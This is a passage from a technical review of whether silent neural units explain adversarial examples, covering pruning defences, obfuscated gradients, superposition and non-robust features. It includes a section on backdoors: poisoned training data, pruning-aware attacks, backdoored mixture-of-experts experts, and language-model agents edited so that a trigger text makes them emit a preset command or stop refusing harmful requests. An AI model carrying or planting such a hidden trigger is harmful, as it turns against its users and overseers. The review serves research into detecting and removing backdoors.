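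| Fully connected, moderate sparsity | 75.9% | 98.3% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| Fully connected, high sparsity | 95.2% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional, no penalty | 51.3% | 99.1% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| Convolutional, moderate sparsity | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Convolutional, high sparsity | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

Robustness first rose and then fell as the networks had more silent units, whereas it might be expected to fall throughout if silent units were the main weakness. The figures for silent units are averages per image, though, so the number of dead units could have changed differently. Guo and colleagues did not use PGD either.

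Later studies disagree about whether pruning improves robustness. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, found that removing whole filters or layers improved it even when they trained only on clean images. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, found that sparse weights help. *Deadwooding* (2022) argues that pruning makes networks more vulnerable. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, say that robustness typically improves as networks become more complex, which makes it hard to combine with sparsity. They therefore choose which weights to keep by how much each one affects the loss under attack, because choosing by size alone ignores robustness.

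Part of the disagreement may come from how much each study removed and how it retrained the network. Weight pruning can also help for reasons unrelated to silent units. If pruning removes three quarters of the weights in the fully connected digit unit described earlier and leaves the rest unchanged, an attacker can raise its pre-activation by at most about 0.8, down from 3.1, whether or not the unit was ever silent. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) attributes its gains to the same mechanism. Its classifiers withstood attacks better with sparse principal component analysis than with the ordinary form, because an attacker could change the sparse features less.

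### Stochastic activation pruning

Some defences silence weak activations while the network runs. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) draw units at random from each layer, with probabilities proportional to the size of their outputs. They set units that are never drawn to zero and scale up the rest. For a unit with output h and r draws,

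p = |h| ÷ (sum of absolute outputs in the layer)

chance of keeping the unit = 1 − (1 − p)^r

output if kept = h ÷ (chance of keeping the unit)

With four draws from a layer whose outputs are 5, 3, 1.9 and 0.1, the strongest unit survives 94% of the time and the weakest 4%. When the weakest unit survives, its output is scaled up from 0.1 to about 2.5, so its average contribution is still 0.1. The method therefore adds noise to weak activity without removing it on average, which makes it a poor test of whether that activity causes errors.

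Combined with a form of adversarial training, the defence raised accuracy by almost 8 percentage points under one-step attacks that changed pixels by 16 or 32 on the 0–255 scale. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that it gave no protection, but their test contained a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the version of the defence tested in 2018 did not average the output over several random passes, so it had to draw twice as many units as intended to keep clean accuracy at about 83%. Drawing more units weakened the defence.

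With 100 passes averaged, the original attack produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images at a budget of about 8/255. Adversarial images made for the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. This suggested that the randomness was hiding useful gradients, so Dhillon and Carlini attacked the defended network using gradients from the undefended one, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The random silencing had made adversarial images harder to find, but nearly every image still had an adversarial version within the budget.

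### Keeping only the largest activations

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose k is 2 and the values are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.51, so the rule keeps the first two. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.53, the rule keeps the third instead of the second. If the outgoing weights are 3 for the second unit and −2 for the third, their combined contribution jumps from 1.56 to −1.06.

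The paper deliberately uses these jumps to make gradients useless to an attacker. The aim is to make adversarial examples hard to find, and the paper doesn't claim to eliminate them. The paper also proves that the wider the layers are, the smaller the change needed to alter the activation pattern. Training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image changes.

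Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested networks that kept 10% of the values in each layer. Reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance, because each gradient was valid only over a tiny region. When the researchers averaged gradients over many random points around the image, accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16%, respectively.

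The adversarially trained network was therefore far less robust than one with ordinary ReLUs, such as Mądry and colleagues' network, which kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at the same budget. An attack that cannot reliably find adversarial examples also gives the network little to learn from during adversarial training.

The rule fixes the number of active units in each layer, so an attack can swap units but cannot activate more of them. Attacks still succeeded on almost every image. However, the units they swapped in could have been rarely active ones, so the result does not rule out the dead-unit form of the hypothesis.

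Hidden gradients are a common problem. Athalye and colleagues found them in seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference. Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they examined, although most of the original researchers had tried attacks adapted to their defences. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five usual signs of hidden gradients miss some cases. The gains from CAS also largely disappeared under attacks aimed at its parts.

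*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted a component into the language model Gemma-2 9B that rewrites the model's internal activity using a small number of features. Attack texts made for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time when 11 features were active and 21.2% when 310 were. Sparser activity disrupted these attacks, but the same caution applies here because the figures do not show how well attacks designed for the modified model would work.

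### Active units in adversarially trained networks

If silent units make a network vulnerable, adversarial training might reduce their number or influence, but the results of counting them are mixed. Suri and Evans found that adversarial training set more of the last-layer features to zero in a VGG-19 network. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, found more always-on channels after adversarial training in every design they tested, and the number usually rose with the training budget. They counted a channel as always on only if at least 95% of its positions were active on every image in the data set.

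Both results can hold in the same network if fewer units switch between on and off, which would also make the network simpler. Carletti and colleagues also found more near-duplicate channels. However, Yan and colleagues found that adversarial training does not remove all the unusual activity that attacks cause.

Suri and Evans also trained a network with a penalty that limits the influence of any single unit, and almost all its units had non-zero outputs. PGD fooled this network 49.5% of the time, and fooled an adversarially trained network with far more silent units 50.7% of the time. However, attacks on 16 individual units succeeded 66.9% of the time on the penalised network and only 47.9% on the adversarially trained one, so the penalised network was less robust than the PGD result suggested. The comparison therefore doesn't show that networks with very different numbers of silent units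 can be similarly robust.

Recent work on sparsity mostly does not measure dead units. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) links sparse activity to solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. As in the earlier work of Peng and colleagues, this is robustness to changes inside the network, not to changes in pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel concentrates the gradient on fewer pixels, but this can happen whatever share of the hidden units is active. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reconstructed a network's internal activity from a fixed number of features. The error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained version, but this small difference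 is little evidence about silent units.

Carletti and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what robustness depends on. They froze every layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 except the last, then retrained the last layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, so each image still activated the same hidden units. In a network trained with a Euclidean budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while accuracy under a fresh PGD attack fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. Much of the network's robustness therefore depended on how the last layer weighted the hidden units, and an attacker could exploit the new weights even though the units each image activated had not changed.

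## Backdoors that do use dormant units

Backdoors are the clearest case of a network failing because an input activates units that ordinary data leaves inactive. The attacker controls the training data or the weights, so they can shape what a dormant unit detects and how it affects the output. An attacker who can only change the input has to work with the units as training left them.

### How a trigger gets its own units

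The loss does not adjust the weights of a unit that is dead on the whole training set. But an attacker who poisons the training set adds images that contain the trigger. A unit that responds only to the trigger is active on those images, so training adjusts its incoming weights to detect the trigger and its outgoing weights to produce the attacker's label. When the user then tests the network on clean images, the unit is dead.

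*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated this on MNIST. In one experiment, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, made the network label each digit as the next one up. The network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits with the added pixel. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data. Some filters in its first layer appeared to detect only the trigger.

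A backdoor trigger does not have to stay within a perturbation budget. Suppose a unit has a weight of 5 on the corner pixel, no other weights and a bias of −2. A fully bright pixel gives a pre-activation of 3 and switches the unit on. If the pixel starts black, an attacker limited to a change of 0.3 can only raise the pre-activation from −2 to −0.5, so the unit stays off. An ordinary adversarial perturbation may therefore fail to activate even a unit that exists to cause errors.

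A second experiment used photographs of traffic signs, and one of the triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network labelled about 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. In its last convolutional layer, three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other units. The comparison used average activations, so it could have missed a unit that also responded to a few clean images. This time the first layer had no filters dedicated to the trigger. The trigger appeared at many sizes and angles, and *BadNets* suggests that the network built up its detector over several layers.

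### Pruning in order of clean activity

If a backdoor depends on units that clean data never uses, a defender can remove it without knowing the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested this on three backdoored networks. One was a face-recognition network that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The other two triggers were a noise pattern added to spoken digits and a sticker on traffic signs. The researchers measured each unit's average activity on clean data, then deleted units from the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the least active.

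Pruning went through roughly three phases. At first it removed units that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and this affected neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor. It then reached units that triggered inputs activate but clean inputs do not, and the backdoor stopped working while clean accuracy held. Finally it reached units that clean inputs activate, and clean accuracy fell.

The backdoor's success rate dropped sharply once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units, depending on the network. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. These percentages include all the units removed in the first phase, so they don't measure the share of units that the backdoor occupied.

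Defenders don't have the trigger, so they cannot test whether pruning has disabled the backdoor. Liu and colleagues therefore kept pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic-sign recognition. The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because it succeeds if the model gives any wrong label.

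They also tried fine-tuning, which briefly retrains the network on clean data, and fine-pruning, which prunes first and then fine-tunes. The table gives the backdoor's success rate. The "pruning-aware" attacker expects the defender to prune.

| Network | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
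| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning often left the ordinary backdoors in place. Clean data does not activate their units, so fine-tuning does not correct them, just as it does not correct dead units. This does not explain the face network, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor. That backdoor probably also depended on weights that clean faces use.

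### Backdoors in units that clean data also uses

The pruning-aware attacks show that a backdoor does not need units that are dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues produced networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same units. In the face network, about 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of input, so deleting them did not weaken the backdoor. Further pruning weakened it only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the attack was not pruning-aware.

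Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger of such a backdoor could either suppress units that clean inputs activate or change how strongly shared units respond. Ordinary adversarial attacks can also do both.

Later backdoors have survived pruning even when the attacker did not design them to. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied spiking networks, whose units build up input over time and send a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold. The trigger changed only the timing of events in a recording, not the number at each pixel. In each of six combinations of data set and network design, the researchers deleted the least active units in the layer before the output until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 percentage points. The backdoor's success rate did not change in three combinations and fell by 12 to 28 percentage points in the others, with large differences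 between training runs.

Riaño and colleagues conclude that the backdoor sits in units that also do normal work. They attribute this to the attacker changing only the training data, not the weights. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack in *BadNets* also worked through training data and produced dedicated units. The form of the trigger may matter more. A bright pixel in an otherwise always dark corner is something new to detect, while a change in timing rearranges events that ordinary units already respond to. Riaño and colleagues tested only pruning, without the fine-tuning that normally follows it.

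Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *BadSNN*, report a similar problem with a backdoor that responds to unusually high activity across a spiking network. They tried two pruning methods, CLP and ANP, which target units that seem to serve a backdoor rather than those with low activity.

| Data set | Measure | Before | After CLP | After ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 87.2% | 83.8% | 28.9% |
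| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success | 82.7% | 72.6% | 98.4% |
| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | 87.4% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Traffic signs | Backdoor success | 85.0% | 100% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 61.2% | 66.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Backdoor success | 74.2% | 6.7% | 100% |

Miah and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor and normal behaviour share units. But the success rates near 100% are weaker evidence than they seem, because a network with 1% or 3% clean accuracy has probably collapsed into giving the target label to almost every image, with or without a trigger. The CIFAR-100 network is a clear exception, since CLP removed most of its backdoor and its clean accuracy rose.

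Pruning is similarly limited against other backdoor designs. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a vision transformer backdoor that uses units that are not dormant on clean images. Pruning removed 644 units, or 3.5% of those in the feed-forward layers, before clean accuracy had fallen by 4.5 percentage points, but it missed the units the backdoor relied on. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), pruning weakened an image backdoor only after removing enough units to lower clean accuracy substantially.

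A backdoor's location can also depend on what it does. *ToxScreen* (2026) removed parts of backdoored language models, including whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. A backdoor that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests disappeared faster than the model's general ability, but one that changed the sentiment of its answers did not. Removing half the parts cut the sentiment backdoor's success from 46% to about 26%, and the model's score on MMLU, a four-choice test, from 0.58 to about 0.44. Guessing scores 0.25, so the backdoor's success and the model's above-chance score both fell by a little over 40%.

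### Experts that are idle on one task

Many large language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert is therefore a large group of units that can stay idle together.

In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) placed backdoors in pairs of experts that a model rarely used on the task under attack. In three open models, the trigger produced the attacker's output more than 98% of the time on most tasks, and the backdoored models mostly performed about as well on clean inputs as models fine-tuned without poisoned data.

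To test whether these experts caused the behaviour, the researchers set their outputs to zero on 200 triggered inputs per model. The backdoor's success rate fell from at least 98% to zero in all three models, while silencing the same number of other experts left it intact. But when the researchers forced clean inputs through the backdoored experts, none of the 200 produced the attacker's output. The backdoor therefore needed these experts both to be active and to receive the internal signals that the trigger produces.

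The backdoor can also work through experts that are heavily used on other tasks. In one test on the model OLMoE, Wang and colleagues chose two experts that handled 4.5% and 9.9% of tokens on the target task, general instruction following. On an unrelated task, summarising conversations, the same two were the most used in their layer, handling 72% and 55% of tokens. The backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 triggered inputs, and the quality of the summaries did not fall. "Dormant" here describes an expert's use on one kind of data, so this resembles the class-rare form of the hypothesis more than the dead-unit form.

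Placing the backdoor in rarely used experts helped the attack but wasn't essential. In Mixtral, backdoors meant to insert an insult into answers succeeded 97.8% of the time in rarely used experts and 84.5% of the time in heavily used ones. For sorting news by topic, the success rates were 99.6% and 100%.

Deleting rarely used experts is a damaging defence because they can matter elsewhere. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in both models tested, but accuracy at classifying products fell from 74.8% to 46.3% in Mixtral and from 52% to 24% in OLMoE. Sending tokens to other experts instead did less damage. In OLMoE, this cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.5% and left accuracy at 47%, while in Mixtral the backdoor still worked on 18% of triggered inputs and accuracy fell to 56.3%.

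### Dormant units in large language models

In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor by editing fewer than ten units in the last feed-forward layer of language models that act as agents. Software carries out the commands these models write. When a chosen piece of text appeared in the edited model's context, the model produced a short command chosen in advance. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had found the underlying weakness in February 2026.

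Zeng and colleagues call a unit dormant if silencing it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Its output does not have to be zero. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In two of the models, they could silence 128 units in the layer together and keep the average divergence below 0.001. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on how much probability moves from some next tokens to others:

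average shift ≤ √(KL ÷ 2) = √(0.001 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.022

On average, then, silencing all 128 units moves at most about 2% of the probability.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the edit changed seven of the layer's more than 12,000 units. With the edit fitted to 23 examples, the model produced the full command in 98.8% of triggered test cases, and with 2,405 examples it did so in 99.7%. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, editing six units succeeded in 51.0% of cases with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

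The researchers saw no leakage, meaning that the command never appeared without the trigger. One Nemotron test covered 2,169 trigger-free cases, so by the 3/N rule used earlier for silent units, the true leakage rate could still be as high as 0.14% if those cases were independent. Ordinary performance changed little. Qwen completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks before the edit and 37 after it, a difference that could be chance.

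These success rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked the model's predictions one token at a time. They do not measure how often an edited agent working freely would complete a harmful action.

The edited units had unusually large or small weights for their layer, along with other regularities. A detector based on these signs caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) without comparing them to the originals, and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). All the edited models were variants of the same three originals and had the same kind of edit, so the detector may do worse on other models or edits.

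Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to inspect the weights. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the edited models but gave no verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.1% of the edited models and mistook 41.2% for clean. It correctly identified 93.2% of the clean ones.

The researchers advise model hosts and suppliers to audit the weights and compare them with the declared original, because this edit changes a few weights by a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many slightly. They also advise users to limit an agent's permissions, log its actions and require approval for consequential commands. They did not test whether pruning dormant units removes the backdoor.

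### Implications for ordinary adversarial examples

Backdoors confirm part of what the dead-unit form of the hypothesis requires, which is that a unit silent on clean data can determine a network's output once something activates it. Tests on clean data do not reveal this. But backdoors do not show that ordinary training produces such units, though it does leave spare ones. In *BadNets*, the units acquired their function from triggered training examples. In the Microsoft study, the chosen units had little effect until the researchers rewrote their weights.

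The leftover weights of a dead unit could still help an attacker. Suppose the unit feeds the scores of ten classes, and its ten outgoing weights are in random order. In 90% of cases, at least one wrong class has a larger weight than the true class, so switching the unit on would raise that wrong class's score relative to the true one. This is useful to an attacker who will accept any wrong label. However, nothing in ordinary training makes the effect large enough to change the label, or lets a small perturbation switch the unit on. An attacker who plants a backdoor can make the effect large enough, and doesn't need a small perturbation because the trigger can be as obvious as a pair of sunglasses.

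An attacker with full control of training can build a backdoor that reliably causes errors through units that are regularly active on clean data, so a successful adversarial example does not by itself show that a silent unit was involved.

Fine-pruning is a useful check on the removal test for adversarial examples. It shows that deleting units in order of their activity on clean inputs, least active first, can reveal errors that depend on dormant units, provided the attacker has not moved the backdoor into units that clean inputs also activate. Suri and Evans ran the nearest equivalent test for ordinary attacks and found no sign of such dependence, but they did not choose which units to delete by activity.

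## Explanations that do not need dead units

Adversarial examples exist in untrained networks and in networks whose units have no off state. Several explanations therefore do not involve silent units, although most of them are compatible with silent units contributing to some attacks.

### Networks with random weights

Take a linear classifier that multiplies d inputs by random weights and outputs the sign of the total, f(x). Suppose each input has a size of about 1, which gives the whole input a length of about √d, and that the weights have a variance of 1/d. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so f(x) is typically about 1 in size. The gradient is the weight vector, whose length is also about 1. An attacker who moves the input straight along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks f(x), flips the sign after a distance of

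|f(x)| ÷ (length of the gradient) ≈ 1

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 pixel values, √d is about 55, so a change of about 2% of the image's length is typically enough.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extend this argument to random ReLU networks in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. The gradient of such a network changes when units switch on or off, but they prove that it changes very little within a fairly large distance of a given input. A single gradient step therefore flips the sign of the output with high probability. Each unit has an even chance of being on for that input, and only units that are on contribute to the gradient. Some units switch during the step, but their combined effect is small, so the attack works through units that were already on. The theorem requires a fixed depth. A very deep random network outputs nearly the same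 value for every input, so an attacker can barely change the output.

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, prove a similar result for layers of any width and almost any activation function. They also describe an exception, in which each unit switches on only when its weighted sum exceeds 1 and the inputs are so small that every sum stays far below that. All the units are then off, so a small perturbation does not change the output, and the silent units protect the network as they do in certified training.

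Some of the theorems cover units with no off state. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) considers activation functions such as tanh, which turns a negative pre-activation into a negative output instead of zero. Reversing the sign of an input then reverses the sign of the network's output, so each of the two classes takes up half of a suitable set of inputs. In high dimensions, nearly every point in such a set lies close to any region that fills half of it, and so to the other class. The proof requires random weights only in the first layer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, one gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial example at essentially the smallest possible distance. This proof does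 not cover ReLU.

Adversarial examples therefore do not require dead units or any other product of training. But trained networks differ from random ones, so they could be vulnerable for additional reasons, including silent units.

### Input directions that training does not control

The weights of a dead unit get no gradient from the data, and neither does a weight in an active unit if the input it multiplies is zero on every training example. For example, a weight on a pixel that is always black in training keeps its random starting value. An attacker who brightens that pixel changes the output of every active unit with a weight on it.

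The unused direction can also be a combination of pixels. If two pixels always have the same value, training controls the sum of their weights but not the difference. An attacker can then raise one pixel and lower the other.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse the general case, in which the data never vary along ℓ of the d input directions. They train only the first layer of a network with m hidden units, k of which are active on the input in question. With standard random starting weights, the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions very probably has a length of at least

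√( (k/m) · (ℓ/d) ÷ 2 )

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is 0.35. Melamed and colleagues also prove that when the unused directions greatly outnumber the hidden units, a single direction can flip the label of every input, if the attacker moves far enough along it. The proof uses only the active units, though silent ones may also switch on.

Real images vary in most directions, but much more in some than in others. Melamed and colleagues found that 90% of the variation lies in 98 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 86 of 784 for MNIST. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) argues that training learns the low-variance directions, but slowly. If the high-variance directions alone cannot separate the classes, a good classifier also needs the low-variance ones, but training usually ends before the classifier has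 learned to use them well. In a linear model with squared error, a direction with a thousandth of the variance takes about a thousand times as many steps to learn. Rarely active units learn slowly for much the same reason.

Weight decay shrinks the leftover weights in unused directions just as it shrinks those of a dead unit, so if it makes a network more robust, the improvement could come from either. When Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 32 dimensions, networks with smaller starting weights in the first layer took larger perturbations to fool, except when the attack had to stay within those 32 dimensions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues that the leftover weights in this setting fall to zero once training converges. In practice, training effectively stops much earlier, because the gradient becomes tiny once the network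 classifies every example correctly by a comfortable margin.

Attacks may often use low-variance directions, but they do not have to. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) divided an image's component in each direction by that direction's normal spread, then measured how much the results varied among the lowest-variance directions. On CIFAR-10, this measure was higher for a random attacked image than for a random clean one 93% of the time with an iterative attack, and every time with a one-step attack. But as described earlier, Carlini and Wagner could fool an MNIST network with images that did not show this difference, and found no difference on CIFAR-10.

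Skycak's *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* illustrates the idea with a small MNIST network. The input pattern that would activate a unit most strongly looked like random noise. The average of the real digits, weighted by how strongly each one activated the unit, looked much more like a digit. Adding the noise-like pattern for a unit that detects zeros to a picture of a seven could make the network classify it as a zero. The demonstration reports no success rates and ignores the activation function for deeper units.

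This explanation competes with the dead-unit form of the hypothesis because it predicts that attacks would still succeed with every dead unit removed. Both mechanisms can also contribute to the same attack, since a perturbation along unused directions might happen to switch on a dead unit.

### Superposition

A network can represent more features than it has units if it lets them overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose two hidden units have to represent four features:

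h₁ = x₁ − x₃

h₂ = x₂ − x₄

The network takes the score for feature 1 from h₁, feature 3 from −h₁, feature 2 from h₂ and feature 4 from −h₂. This works as long as features 1 and 3 rarely occur together, and likewise 2 and 4. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), feature 1 has the highest score, 0.6. If an attacker raises feature 3 to 0.15, both hidden units stay active, but the score for feature 1 falls to 0.45. Feature 2 then has the highest score, 0.5, although feature 1 is still the largest in the input.

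Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When each feature appeared in fewer inputs, the networks packed in more features, and the same relative perturbation caused larger reconstruction errors, though vulnerability dipped temporarily when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, as in the example above. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one.

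Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found the same mechanism in a classifier that had fewer hidden units than classes and no ReLUs, so no unit could be off. The correct class followed from a simple sum of the inputs, so they could check that an attack had not changed it. The perturbations that PGD found pointed almost exactly in the direction predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the classifier had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

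Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer before the class scores. When that layer had two units, the overlaps between classes largely predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the true class and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten units the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

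Superposition also complicates the case for weight decay. In transformers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay might therefore remove leftover weights while increasing interference. But this comparison measured the structure of the attacks, not how often they succeeded.

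The evidence for larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than that of an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. The near-duplicate channels that Carletti and colleagues found after adversarial training could also explain the result, since repeated activity is easier to reconstruct.

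They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on 100,000 images of each kind:

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a bug that had exaggerated the difference between clean and adversarial images in their graph of these counts. In the last stage, PGD images still activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while images from the one-step attack activated only 2% more.

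These counts are of features, and each feature can involve many units, so a higher count does not show that any silent unit switched on. The counts also do not show whether the extra features are rare across all clean images or normal for the predicted class, so the class confound applies here too. PGD's very confident errors may explain some of the increase in the last stage. An autoencoder may also need more features to describe any unfamiliar activity, whether or not it causes an error.

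Superposition predicts that attacks will switch some silent units on. Gorton and Lewis explain that a network can use negative biases to keep small amounts of interference below zero. Suppose a ReLU unit has a bias of −0.3 and responds to a feature that overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising all 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the unit's input, so the unit switches on with an output of 0.2. The unit is not dead, because it responds whenever its own feature is present. This fits the class-rare form of the hypothesis. It also fits the unfamiliar-pattern form, because ordinary images would hardly ever contain all 50 features at once.

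### Non-robust features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter. To test this, they altered images so that a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). With randomly chosen wrong labels, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also appear in real images of the chosen class.

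Units that detect such patterns regularly activate on clean images of the target class. This explanation therefore supports the class-rare form of the hypothesis and is an alternative to the dead-unit form.

Crawford and colleagues argue that some adversarial examples are instead "adversarial bugs", errors that depend on the accidents of one trained network. To identify them, they trained four more networks from different random starts. They scored each attack by how far it changed the four networks' average prediction, divided by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation carries patterns the other networks recognise, and a score near 0 suggests a bug. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly raise the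 loss.

| Perturbation budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Crawford and colleagues deliberately made attacks that did not affect the other networks, and these bugs were fragile. Slight random rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original label in 86% of cases, but left 95% of ordinary PGD examples with the attacker's label. A network trained on the bugs and their wrong labels did no better, or barely better, than chance on clean images.

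If dead units cause errors, many of those errors should look like bugs, because which units die depends partly on the random start and on noise during training, and a dead unit's outgoing weights may favour different classes in different networks. If so, dead units can explain very few of the errors that PGD causes in the ordinary network at the usual budget of 8/255. Bugs are also most common at 1/255, where an attacker is least able to switch a silent unit on. Neither point is conclusive, since PGD may use non-robust features because they raise the loss more, even when a dead unit would also have worked. Dead units could explain more of the errors in adversarially trained networks, where over a third of successful attacks at 8/255 look like bugs, but a bug does not have to involve a silent unit.

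### The range of images a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at inputs instead of units. They define a class's perceptual manifold as every possible image that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy from their variance λ along each principal direction:

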